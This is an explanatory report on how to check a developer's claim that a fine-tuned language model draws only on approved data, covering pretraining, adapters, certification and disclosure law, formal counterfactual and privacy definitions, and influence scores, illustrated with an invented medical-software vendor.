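# Verifying claims that a fine-tuned model draws only on a restricted set of data

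## The claim, who makes it, and how a fine-tuned model is made

An isolation claim is a developer's statement that an AI model's outputs depend only on a particular body of data, called approved data. Approved data may include licensed text, public-domain works, documents that a client has cleared, or anything else the developer has permission to use. Excluded data is everything the claim rules out. A developer that trained a whole model on approved data and kept good records is in a fair position to defend such a claim. The claim is much harder to defend when one company trained a language model on a large part of the public internet and a second company adapted it with a small, carefully chosen collection. Most specialised language models are made in this second way.

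### Pretraining, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that start out random. Pretraining is the long first stage of setting them. A training program runs through an enormous corpus, has the model assign a probability to each next token, and slightly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. This reduces the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). After trillions of these predictions, the model can produce grammatical prose, many facts and some passages from the corpus word for word. The result is a base model, and what it can produce from its weights alone, with no document in its input, is its parametric knowledge.

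Each pretraining update changes a large share of the weights by a tiny amount, and the next update changes the same weights again, so nobody can tell from the final weights which document contributed what.

Fine-tuning continues the training procedure from where pretraining stopped, on a smaller and more selective dataset. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) explains that a base model is often a starting point, and that the company that fine-tunes it need not be the one that pretrained it. If W is the base model's weights and ΔW is the total change made in fine-tuning, the specialised model's weights are W + ΔW. Ordinary fine-tuning never resets W to zero, so the specialised model begins with everything the base model had, though the changes may weaken or mask some of what the base model could do.

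With an adapter, this is visible in the files. An adapter is a small set of added weights that a developer trains while leaving the base model's weights fixed. The best-known kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, works on the large grids of numbers (matrices) that make up most of a model. For example, a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA trains two smaller matrices, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), and the model then uses W + BA wherever it used W before. B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, under 1% of the number in W. (DoRA, a later variant, also trains a set of scaling factors.) The developer can ship the adapter as a separate file or permanently add BA into W, but the adapter does nothing without the base model in either case.

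### An invented example: the medical vendor

Suppose a vendor of medical software downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for others to run and modify. The developer pretrained it on 15 trillion tokens, mostly web text. The vendor buys a licence to a collection of medical articles totalling 50 million tokens, fine-tunes the model on them, and tells hospitals that the model's answers draw only on the licensed articles.

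The articles come to one token for every 300,000 in the pretraining corpus. That ratio is a poor guide to their influence, since the last text a model trains on can shape its tone and format far more than its length would suggest. Even so, the model could already write English, do arithmetic and describe what a kidney does before the vendor fine-tuned it. The pretraining corpus also overlaps with the articles in subject, because 15 trillion tokens of web text will almost certainly include encyclopaedia entries on diseases, journal abstracts and patients' forum posts. If a nurse asks about a drug interaction and the answer agrees with a licensed article, the agreement does not show that the answer came from that article.

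The vendor still has good reasons to start from a pretrained model. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, notes that training compute is typically proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training examples. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per weight per token. If the model has 8 billion weights, pretraining took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and one pass through the articles takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A single chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need 57 years for the pretraining and an hour and forty minutes for the pass through the articles. The vendor also couldn't skip pretraining, because the articles' 50 million tokens are far too few to produce a fluent general model of that size.

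A developer that fine-tunes another company's model may not know what that model was trained on, because many companies that publish a model's weights publish nothing about its training data. Lee and colleagues record the term "semi-closed" for this arrangement. A contributor to an online discussion among open-source developers, *Can a derivative of non-open-source AI be considered Open Source AI?*, counted about 20 language models built on closed or merely open-weight bases such as Llama and Mistral. Their makers could be fairly open about their own fine-tuning data, but they could not disclose what Meta and Mistral had kept back. The medical vendor would likewise be able to list every article in its approved data but would have no list of the excluded data.

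### Who makes such claims

The most public cases involve copyright. OpenAI has argued that it could not have built ChatGPT without copyrighted material, so a rival that can do without it has a selling point. Silicon Republic's *New AI model gets 'fairly trained' licence from non-profit* (2024) reports that 273 Ventures markets its KL3M language models as free of copyright problems and says it does not scrape the internet for them. Such assurances matter to customers because a business that builds on a model may be drawn into a dispute over how someone else trained it.

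Adobe's recent litigation indicates that disputes over a fine-tuned model are likely to concern its pretraining data. Adobe's image generator, Firefly, has a reputation for clean sourcing; even the Joseph Saveri Law Firm, on its page about the case against Adobe, describes Firefly as trained on licensed images whose creators receive yearly payments. The case concerns SlimLM, Adobe's family of small language models for mobile devices. According to the complaint in *Kleiner v Adobe* (2026), Adobe pretrained SlimLM on a public dataset called SlimPajama-627B and then fine-tuned it on DocAssist, a specialised dataset that its own team had built. The author Arthur Kleiner alleges that SlimPajama derives from a collection containing Books3, a corpus of pirated books. Bloomberg Law's *Adobe Hit With Copyright Suit Over Training AI on Pirated Books* (2026) notes a similar suit by another author, Elizabeth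 Lyon, two months earlier. These are allegations, and nothing in them suggests that Adobe ever made an isolation claim for SlimLM. The case still resembles that of the medical vendor, because Kleiner objects to the pretraining data and the provenance of DocAssist does not answer that objection.

Claims made to protect confidentiality are narrower. A firm that fine-tunes models for several banks or law practices may promise each client that no other client's documents can affect that client's model. This claim excludes only a few known sets of files, and usually no one is concerned about the web text used to train the base model.

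Researchers sometimes need a model trained only on text from before a certain date. For example, an economist who wants to know whether a model could have forecast the 2020 recession from the evidence available in 2019 needs one trained on no text from 2020 or later. Fine-tuning a current model on old newspapers would not provide this, because the base model was already trained on accounts of the recession. Even a single sentence in the training data that gives the outcome can spoil such a study.

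Safety claims define the excluded data by subject. A developer may say that a model cannot help anyone make a pathogen more dangerous because it never learned the relevant virology. The developer may have removed those documents from the corpus before pretraining (data filtering). A copyright owner can object to the copying of one book whatever the model does with it, but a safety claim depends on what a determined user could get the model to do, and fragments that are harmless separately may matter in combination.

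### What certificates and disclosure rules require

A hospital that wanted more than the vendor's word could look for a certificate, or for the disclosures that European and Californian law now require. The certification scheme and both sets of rules rely on documents, and none of their published requirements includes testing the model.

Fairly Trained, a non-profit organisation, runs the main certificate for licensed training data. Its founder told Scientific American, in *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, that certification was the easiest and quickest way to show which companies train on licensed work. Under Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*, all the training data must fall into one of four categories:

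- data that someone with the necessary rights has supplied for training under a contract;
- data under an open licence suited to the use;
- data in the public domain everywhere;
- data that the developer fully owns.

The applicant must also have a robust process for checking what rights its suppliers hold and for recording which data went into each training run. It files a written submission, which Fairly Trained reviews, sometimes asking for more information. Fairly Trained then re-evaluates the certificate every year. Annual fees range from $500 to $6,000 depending on revenue, plus a submission fee of at most $500. Between reviews, Fairly Trained relies heavily on companies to report any change of practice that would disqualify them, though it can also withdraw a certificate when new information emerges.

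Any third-party or open model that the applicant uses must meet the same data requirements, and so must any model that generated synthetic training data. The base model apparently does not need its own certificate, but its training data must qualify. The medical vendor therefore fails, because 15 trillion tokens of general web text will not fit the four categories. With a semi-closed base model, the vendor would also have nothing to submit about that model's training data.

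Many AI products combine several models. An image generator, for example, might use one to interpret the prompt and another to draw. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* later introduced a separate badge for companies that have only some of these models certified, provided they tell users which elements are certified and which are not. This is sensible for a product with separable parts, but a fine-tuned model is harder to divide. The vendor might present its adapter as a separate model trained only on licensed articles, which would be accurate in a narrow sense. Neither the requirements nor the update mentions adapters, but on the natural reading of the third-party rule, an adapter "uses" the base model it modifies. A badge for the adapter alone would also give a hospital very little information about where the answers come from.

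In March 2024, KL3M became the first language model to pass Fairly Trained's certification. In late 2025, it was still the only language model among the thirteen entries on Fairly Trained's list, most of which were music companies.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until August 2027. All providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form requires considerable detail about scraped data, including the names of the crawlers and a list of the top 10% of internet domains by volume of content. It requires almost nothing about licensed data, on the reasoning that the rightsholders already know what they agreed to. The medical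 vendor could therefore account for all its licensed articles with a few ticks. It would tick one box to confirm that it has concluded commercial licences and another for the type of content, such as text. For overall size, it would choose one of three ranges. The lowest range for text is under 1 billion tokens, and the highest is over 10 trillion.

In practice the vendor would not have to fill in the form. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification makes a significant difference, and the indicative test is whether it used more than a third of the original training compute. To reach a third, the vendor would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, which is 100,000 times what it has. If a company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the base model is below the Act's "systemic risk" tier, the threshold becomes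 a third of 10²³ operations, which is about 14,000 times what the vendor used. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines acknowledges that most fine-tuning will fall outside the obligations, and presents this as support for innovation.

A modifier that did cross the threshold would report only the data used for its modification, but it would also have to name the base model and link to that model's own summary where one is available. A reader who looks only at the modifier's summary could find nothing but licensed text and wrongly conclude that the model was trained on nothing else. The base model's summary may also have gaps, because the provider of a model from before August 2025 can omit information it cannot retrieve without disproportionate effort, as long as it states and justifies the omission.

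The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may verify that a provider has filled in the template correctly. But the Commission says the office will not go through individual works or check whether a provider trained on specific content.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, applies to smaller developers too. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) counts fine-tuning as training and defines a developer to include anyone who substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use, with no compute threshold. Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 3111* has required developers to post a high-level summary covering twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether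 they contain copyrighted material, and when the developer collected them.

It is unclear whether the medical vendor would also have to describe the pretraining corpus. The section's opening words refer to data "used by the developer to train" the system, which would cover only the 50 million licensed tokens. The next clause refers to datasets used "in the development of" the system, which could include the pretraining corpus as well. The law may not apply at all to a tool meant only for a hospital's medical staff, because its definitions do not count them as members of the public.

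The summaries published so far are broad. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) says that OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems under headings such as public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, is challenging the law as compelled speech and argues that even a partial account of its sources could tip off competitors. A district judge refused to block enforcement in March 2026. The federal appeals court heard argument on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, so the duty remains in force. Whatever the court decides, xAI's objection explains why outsiders should not expect companies to publish detailed pretraining records voluntarily.

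Independent auditing may eventually help verify such claims. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that California has followed Connecticut and Virginia in creating a state-recognised framework for AI auditors. A hospital or an insurer could in principle hire such an auditor to examine the vendor's claim. How much the auditor could establish would depend on how much access the vendor and the company behind the base model gave it.

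### Three levels of access

The prover makes the claim about the model, and the verifier checks it. The verifier may have one of three levels of access.

With query access, which an ordinary customer has, the verifier can send prompts to the model and read its responses, sometimes with the probabilities that the model assigned to each token. The hospital could ask the vendor's model for the plot of a well-known novel or the winner of an old football tournament, which the licensed articles presumably don't cover. A run of correct answers would refute the vendor's claim as worded. A refusal would be weak evidence for the claim, since the vendor may have trained the model to decline questions outside medicine or placed a filter in front of it.

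A verifier with access to the weights can remove the filter, observe the activity inside the network, and train the model further to see what resurfaces. The verifier can also compare the weights with those of published base models. If the vendor used an adapter and supplied it as a separate file, the comparison is trivial because the base model is unchanged. Full fine-tuning alters the weights, but such a short run would normally leave them close enough to the original to make the match obvious. However, the weights do not include a list of the documents used in training.

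The verifier needs record access to check such a list, which means access to the weights and the training record. The record consists of the datasets, the order in which the model was trained on them, the settings, and copies of the model saved during training. With these, a verifier could rerun part of the training and check whether it produces the same weights. The verifier would still need some assurance that the record is genuine, which signed logs and cryptographic proofs of training are meant to provide.

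The medical vendor could offer record access for its own fine-tuning run, and every document might be genuine, but the record of the pretraining run belongs to another company. Unless that company cooperates, the verifier will have documentation for only about one in every 300,000 tokens the model was trained on.

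## Four meanings of "draws only on"

The vendor told hospitals that the model's answers draw only on the licensed articles. That could mean at least four things, and different evidence would refute each, so what a verifier should ask for depends on which one the vendor meant.

- Provenance: the developer used only approved data at every stage of training, including the pretraining of the base model. One excluded document in any of those runs makes the claim false, even if it had no detectable effect.
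- Counterfactual: for every prompt, the model gives each possible output the probability it would have had if training had gone ahead without the excluded data. The claim fails if the probabilities differ for any prompt.
- Content: no output conveys information that is in the excluded data and absent from the approved data. A counterexample is an output that does.
- Attribution: for every output, a named method puts the influence of the excluded data below a stated threshold. An output that scores above the threshold refutes the claim.

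A true provenance claim almost guarantees the counterfactual one, since leaving out data that the developer never used changes nothing. The exception is data that influences the model indirectly, for example through training text written by another model. Neither claim guarantees anything about content. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) quotes the US Supreme Court's example of two poets, each ignorant of the other, who compose identical poems. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training data contained no in-copyright pictures of Mickey Mouse. The model can still draw him because the data included people's own photographs of things like Mickey Mouse merchandise.

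Conversely, the vendor's model might state only facts found in the licensed articles and still have learned its English from the web. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* makes a similar distinction in computer security between theories of information flow, which concern causes, and theories of information sharing, which concern what one party's data reveals about another's.

### Noninterference and the retraining standard

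The counterfactual reading has the longest formal history. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed noninterference as a definition of security for a computer that people with different clearances share. As Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, explains it, secret users do not interfere with public users if nothing the secret users do can influence any output that the public users later see. The definition compares two runs of the same machine:

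test(α, a) = test(purge(α, dom(a)), a)

Here α is a sequence of commands, a is a further command whose output somebody observes, and dom(a) is the group of users who issued a. The purge function deletes every command in α that was issued by a group that must not influence dom(a). The machine is secure if this deletion never changes the observed output.

Training fits this scheme fairly well if documents are the commands, weights are the machine's state and a prompt is the final command. Purging then means deleting the excluded documents. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture notes on the 1982 paper, points out an implicit assumption that the machine's initial state contains no sensitive information. A vendor that counts only its own fine-tuning run violates this assumption, because the initial state is a base model already trained on 15 trillion tokens of excluded text.

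Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, adapt the definition to a company whose employees may read different documents:

if D_U = D′_U, then Pr[f(x, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[f(x, D′, U) ∈ S]

D and D′ are two possible document collections, U is the group of users asking, and D_U is the part of D that all of them may read. The function f is the whole system, x is the query and S is any set of outputs. Two collections with the same permitted part must therefore produce the same distribution of answers. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) gives a nearly identical definition and adds that forbidden data must not even affect when the model stops writing.

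Both groups of researchers build on pretrained models, and Wutschitz and colleagues explicitly label the pretraining data as open to everyone. That label is reasonable for a law firm that wants to keep one client's files out of another client's answers. The medical vendor can't use it, because its claim excludes the web text used in pretraining.

The retraining standard applies the same comparison to a model that has already learned something it should not have. It compares that model, after some attempt at removal, with one trained from the start without the data. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, state it with a tolerance ε:

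e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[R(Train(D), D, z) ∈ S] / Pr[Train(D without z) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε

R is the removal procedure, z is the training example to remove and S is now any set of models. The formula compares probabilities because training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data can end with different weights. At ε = 0, nobody could tell a model that had z removed from one that had never trained on z. To meet this standard, the vendor's fine-tuning run would have to work as a removal procedure for the whole pretraining corpus.

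Having weights close to those of a retrained model would not be enough. Guo and colleagues describe a simple linear model in which one weight is non-zero only if a particular example was in the training data. A removal procedure that shrinks this weight almost to zero leaves a model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who inspects the weight can still tell that the example was there. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that two datasets with no examples in common can lead to the same weights. This makes forging possible, so a match in weights does not establish which data the developer used.

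Researchers often call retraining from scratch the "gold standard", but Bogen and colleagues put the term in quotation marks because retraining removes only the documents that someone has identified and deleted. If a developer deletes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman it can find and retrains, photographs of people in Spiderman costumes may remain. Deleting everything related to spiders, comic books, red and blue would remove far more than anyone intended. The retraining standard is therefore only as definite as the list of excluded data, which the vendor does not have.

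### Differential privacy

Exact equality is a severe requirement, and differential privacy relaxes it by degrees. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

Pr[Train(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Train(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With δ = 0 and ε = 1, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 2.7. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000. In theory, only values of ε up to 1 guarantee much, though Wutschitz and colleagues note that values up to 10 have protected against practical attacks. At ε = δ = 0, the definition is the same as noninterference if each person may read the data they contributed. A developer usually achieves differential privacy by limiting how much each record can change the weights and adding random noise.

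This guarantee covers only one record, or one person's records, at a time, which limits its use for an isolation claim. For a group of n records, ε becomes nε. Tiwari and colleagues make this point about collections of between 3,000 and 900,000 text samples, and the vendor's excluded set is far larger. If the excluded documents average 1,000 tokens, there are 15 billion of them. Even with an unusually strict ε of 0.001 for each document, the bound for all of them together is e to the power of 15 million, which is too large to rule anything out. Differential privacy can therefore show that a model hardly depends on any particular web page, even if the model depends heavily on the web as a whole.

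### Near access-freeness and clean rooms

Vyas and colleagues wanted a counterfactual definition suited to copyright, where a plaintiff must show both that the defendant had access to a work and that the result is substantially similar. For each copyrighted work C, they imagine a "safe" model trained without access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and every such work,

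max over outputs y of log₂[ p(y | x) / safe_C(y | x) ] ≤ k

The probability of any event, such as producing something close to C, is therefore at most 2^k times its probability under the safe model. If the safe model would reproduce a certain poem by accident with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and k is 20, the real model does so with probability at most 2⁻⁸⁰. If the user pastes the poem into the prompt and asks for a copy, both models will output it, and the real model still satisfies the definition. Vyas and colleagues think this is reasonable because a word processor would also copy the poem.

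The definition restricts outputs and places no limit on what the weights contain. A model whose weights encoded the entire corpus could satisfy it, as long as the model never produced anything too improbable under the safe models. The definition also allows p to use a work's ideas, because copyright protects only their expression.

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that near access-free models can still copy verbatim. Vyas and colleagues' main method combines two models trained on separate parts of the data, and the value of k it achieves varies by prompt. Cohen constructs a training procedure that stores each work under a description of its ideas, so a prompt that describes a children's book without quoting it can return the complete text. The two models disagree so much on that prompt that the bound on k is too weak to rule out copying. Cohen also proves that for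 any fixed k, however small, a user who makes enough queries can reconstruct the whole dataset with a probability above 99%, because each query can leak up to k bits.

Cohen's replacement is named after the clean rooms used in reverse engineering, where a team writes a compatible product from a specification without seeing the original. The comparison model trains on the dataset without a protected work C or anything derived from it. A user can send many prompts and may have outside knowledge. The user is β-blameless if, for every C, they would copy C or any other protected work outside the comparison model's data with probability at most β when using that model. A training procedure is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user of the real model copies a protected work with probability at most κ.

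Differentially private training meets this definition when the dataset contains at most one item derived from any protected work. The bound on the risk is then roughly e^ε · β · N, where N is the number of protected works the data gives access to. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, e^ε · N is about 30 million. For a careful user whose β is one in a billion, the bound is about 3%, which is arguably acceptable for a wedding speech but too high for a novelist. Cohen describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest.

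According to Cohen, the sharpest legal criticism of near access-freeness comes from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who say that someone who copied a work has no defence in showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Other critics doubt that anyone can find every copy and derivative of a work in a web-sized corpus. Cohen accepts that this concern is justified and also applies to differential privacy.

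A more basic problem for the medical vendor is that near access-freeness and the clean-room definition both remove only one work at a time. The comparison model for one textbook can be trained on every other textbook on the web, so a model could pass the test for each work separately and still depend almost entirely on excluded data. These definitions suit a promise not to copy any particular author, but an isolation claim is much broader.

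### Why the counterfactual reading is usually false

The argument against the counterfactual reading applies to almost any fine-tuned model whose base model trained on excluded data. It has four premises.

1. The claim covers every prompt, so one exception refutes it.
2. The base model's weights depend on the excluded data.
3. Fine-tuning starts from those weights and does not erase the dependence.
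4. For at least one prompt, the remaining dependence changes the probabilities of the outputs.

A vendor could try to avoid the first premise by promising only that answers to medical questions are unaffected. This helps less than it seems, because a model trained only on 50 million tokens of articles would struggle to answer medical questions fluently. Suppose the vendor's model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.5, and the model trained on the articles alone gives each one 0.1. The whole answer is then 5¹⁰⁰ times more probable under the vendor's model, a gap of about 232 bits, and a definition with k set high enough to allow that gap would permit practically anything.

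The second premise has exceptions where the excluded data is small and redundant, such as a second copy of an approved document that the training program skipped. The third could fail if fine-tuning were so long and aggressive that nothing of the base model survived, but then the vendor would have gained nothing by starting from it. The fourth is needed because different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, a system that printed the same sentence for every prompt would satisfy the counterfactual reading, but it would be useless to a hospital.

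The vendor's best response is to dispute the comparison. It could argue that, without the web text, it would have started from a base model pretrained on licensed books rather than from random weights. That is a fair point, and the comparison should specify what replaces the excluded data. A capable replacement would probably shrink the gap a good deal but would not eliminate it, because two base models trained on different corpora will give at least slightly different probabilities for some prompt. The vendor can still defend a graded claim that specifies the replacement, the class of prompts and the size of the permitted difference.

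Some developers train the second stage with a formal privacy guarantee and describe the resulting model as private. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, object that such a guarantee gives "absolutely no privacy" to the pretraining data. If the model reveals someone's details from a web page, the developer can only answer that the page was not in the dataset they chose to protect. The paper's figures also indicate how much the first stage contributes to accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, the best differentially private model without pretraining reached about 39% accuracy with ε = 8. With pretraining on 4 billion web images, private fine-tuning reached 86.8% with a much stricter ε of 1.

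The medical vendor would have little reason to cite a guarantee of this kind, because it limits how much the model depends on the licensed articles, but the vendor wants to say that the model depends on nothing else. If ε = δ = 0, the articles would have no effect, and the answers would come entirely from the base model.

### Facts, expression and grammar

Most claimants would reply that they didn't mean the claim to cover grammar. When the vendor says that its answers draw only on licensed articles, it means the medical facts and perhaps the wording, and assumes the model learned English elsewhere. Tramèr and colleagues similarly write about privacy that a company's chat messages are sensitive but the syntax and general structure of a chat message are not, so a model may learn those from public text.

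The reply is a sensible account of what people mean, and clear cases support it. Subject-verb agreement in English is grammar, and the dose in a particular trial is a fact. Between such cases, knowledge of language is hard to separate from knowledge of facts. A model that knows that "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" name the same drug has learned both vocabulary and pharmacology. A model that completes "she needed insulin because her blood" with "sugar was high" is writing idiomatic English and also stating a fact about physiology. Much of what makes a sentence sound natural is knowledge of which things go together in the world.

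*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) studies how language models generalise grammar by estimating the influence of individual training sentences. Other researchers use the same family of methods to trace facts. On this approach, grammatical behaviour depends on training documents, just as factual recall does.

Copyright law draws the line in a different place from the vendor. It protects expression but leaves facts and ideas free to use, so a publisher's lawyer would treat the dose in the trial as free, like grammar. Someone worried about weapons would exclude the facts and not care about the wording. Even the formal definitions leave the boundary to others. Cohen defines one function for a work's unprotected ideas and another for the set of works substantially similar to it, but computes neither, on the grounds that their content comes from the law.

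Restricting data by date works better because, although it still takes judgement, a reader can check that judgement against a calendar. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built models for economists that should know nothing after a given year. They filtered the fine-tuning examples by asking GPT-4.1 whether each conversation referred to anything created after 1999. The filter also had to reject subjects that existed earlier but became important only later, and anything doubtful.

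A vendor can therefore draw the line for outputs if it states which facts, texts or dates it excludes, but nobody has shown how to draw it through the weights of an ordinary model. A vendor that draws the line for outputs has given up the counterfactual reading and adopted the content reading.

### Influence scores

The attribution reading offers a number in place of a yes or no. Its usual basis is the influence function, a statistical estimate of how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, write it in this form:

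influence(z, q) = ∇m(q, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

In this formula, z is a training document, q is the prompt with its answer, and θ is the trained weights. The loss ℓ measures how badly the model predicts z, and m is whatever the auditor wants to explain, such as −log of the probability of the answer. ∇ is the gradient, which gives the direction and rate of change with respect to the weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and measures how strongly the rest of the corpus constrains the weights in each direction. Dividing the score by the number of training documents gives the estimated change in m if the developer had left z out. A large positive score means that the answer would have been less probable without z.

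This formula assumes one stage of training. For a fine-tuned model, Bao and colleagues trace the effect of a pretraining document through both stages:

influence(z, q) = ∇m(q, θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇ℓ_pt(z, θ_pt)

The labels pt and ft mark pretraining and fine-tuning, and I is the identity matrix. Read from right to left, the formula starts with the push that z gave to the base model and works out how far the base weights would have moved without it. It then estimates how much of that movement survives fine-tuning and converts the remainder into a change in the answer. α comes from an assumption, added after training, that fine-tuning kept the weights close to their starting values. Two auditors who choose different values of α can get different scores for the same document.

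For large models, H is too big to invert, so all practical methods approximate the scores. The accuracy of the approximations is a question for tests on finished models, but a threshold causes problems even if the scores are perfect. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, examined models of up to 52 billion weights and found that influence was spread over many sequences, though some had much more influence than others. A threshold for single documents could therefore miss nearly all of the influence. If each of the vendor's 15 billion web documents scored a billionth of the threshold, their total would be 15 times the threshold. Adding the scores can also mislead, because negative scores can cancel positive ones and make the total small.

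The choice of scale also affects which sentences rank highest. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* uses a relative score to stop sentences with large gradients from dominating the ranking, which is sensible for finding relevant sentences. A vendor making an attribution claim needs to state the method, the scale, the threshold and whether the threshold applies to each document or to all of them together. The vendor also needs the documents, because it cannot compute a score for a web page it does not have.

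Wutschitz and colleagues define a source without relying on estimates. A subset of the data is a source of an answer if the system would give the same answer from that subset alone, so the full dataset always qualifies. If the licensed articles qualified, the vendor would have strong support for its claim about that answer. But checking this requires training a model on those articles alone, which is the counterfactual test applied to a single prompt.

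### The medical vendor's hard cases

The vendor's claim is false on the provenance reading because of the base model, and false on the counterfactual reading by the argument above. On the content reading, it is false if the model correctly names the winner of a football tournament that the articles never mention. On the attribution reading, nobody can tell whether it is true without the documents. Four difficult cases would still arise for a narrower claim about medical facts, or for a claim by a rival with a cleaner base model. The table shows whether each case would by itself count against the claim.

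| Case | Provenance | Counterfactual | Content | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact is in both the approved and the excluded data | Yes, if the excluded copy entered training | Yes, if the excluded copy made the answer more or less likely | No | Yes, if the excluded copy scores above the threshold |
| The model paraphrases a passage found only in excluded data | Yes, if the passage entered training | Yes, unless the answer would be equally likely without the passage | Yes | Yes, if the passage scores above the threshold |
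| The model deduces an excluded fact from approved data | No | No, if a model trained on approved data alone would deduce it as often | Depends on whether "found in" includes "follows from" | No, unless other excluded documents score above the threshold |
| A model trained on excluded data wrote some of the approved text | Depends on whether approval extends to the writer's training data | Depends on whether the comparison also retrains the writer | No, if the text counts as approved | No, because the writer's training data is not among the documents scored |

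Suppose a licensed article and a patients' forum both report that grapefruit raises the level of a certain drug. The content reading is satisfied whichever source the model learned this from. Thudi and colleagues compare a similar situation to a toy castle made of borrowed blocks. If two friends lent identical blocks and one wants theirs back, the builder could return the other friend's spare and leave the castle alone. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the friend cares about. A hospital that wants accurate answers may not mind where the model learned about grapefruit, but one that wants every answer to rest on reviewed literature probably will.

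The content reading and its copyright version can give different results for a paraphrase. If the model restates a web-only case report in new words, it conveys excluded information but may well copy no protected expression. A search for matching strings would find nothing. Influence scores might do better, since Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential sequences for their largest model were often related to the output in theme but shared few of its words.

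Deduction is harder to settle. One licensed article might report that drug A blocks a certain enzyme, and another that the body needs this enzyme to clear drug B. The only document stating that A makes B accumulate is an excluded web page. If "found only" means "written down only", a model that infers this from the two articles has stated something found only in excluded data. Most people would call this a legitimate use of the articles. But if the vendor counts everything that follows from approved data as approved, the content claim weakens as models get better at reasoning, which matters a great deal when the withheld facts are dangerous. Prompts can also supply missing premises. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's records that infers the person's health from similar people's records and details in the user's prompt.

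The fourth case is common. Suppose the vendor asks a chatbot to write 10,000 patient leaflets, owns the rights to them, and adds them to its approved data. Any fact that the chatbot took from the web is now in an approved document, so relabelling has made the content claim true. Fairly Trained's certificate avoids this by requiring that the training data of the model that wrote the text also qualify. CommonCanvas raises the same question. Its openly licensed pictures came without suitable captions, so its developers used synthetic ones, as Cooper (2024) describes in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*.

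He and colleagues were careful at both stages of training their economic models. They started from base models trained only on text from before each cut-off, and they screened the fine-tuning examples. Yet 67,136 of those examples came from GPT-3, a model released in 2020, and GPT-4.1 did the screening. The content claim held up in their test, since none of the models with different cut-off years could correctly name a later president. The counterfactual claim is more doubtful because the filter removed conversations about subjects that became important only after 1999, a choice that depended on knowledge of later events.

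## What survives from pretraining after fine-tuning

The argument against the medical vendor's counterfactual claim relied on the assumption that fine-tuning does not erase what the base model learned from excluded data. Experiments mostly support that assumption, although fine-tuning does erase some facts from the model and makes others harder to retrieve. Much of the best evidence comes from models of historical language, because word meanings and discoveries can be dated. If a model fine-tuned on books from before 1820 uses a word in a sense that first appeared in 1970, it probably didn't learn that sense from the books.

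### Why most of it stays

In the notation used earlier for influence scores, one fine-tuning update adds −η∇ℓ(z, θ) to the weights, where z is now a batch of new text and η is a small step size. Suppose the new text has nothing to do with some question q, and let m(q, θ) again be −log of the probability of its correct answer. To a first approximation, the update changes m by

Δm ≈ −η ∇m(q, θ) · ∇ℓ(z, θ)

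The training program never computes ∇m, because q is not in the data. Training therefore makes the old answer less probable only as a side effect, when the two gradients point in partly opposite directions. If they are close to perpendicular, the old answer's probability barely changes.

Fine-tuning runs are also short. If the vendor used 100,000 tokens for each update, one pass through its 50 million licensed tokens would take 500 updates. Developers usually stop when the model no longer improves on a held-out sample of the new text, and they have no reason to continue until the model loses what it learned from web text.

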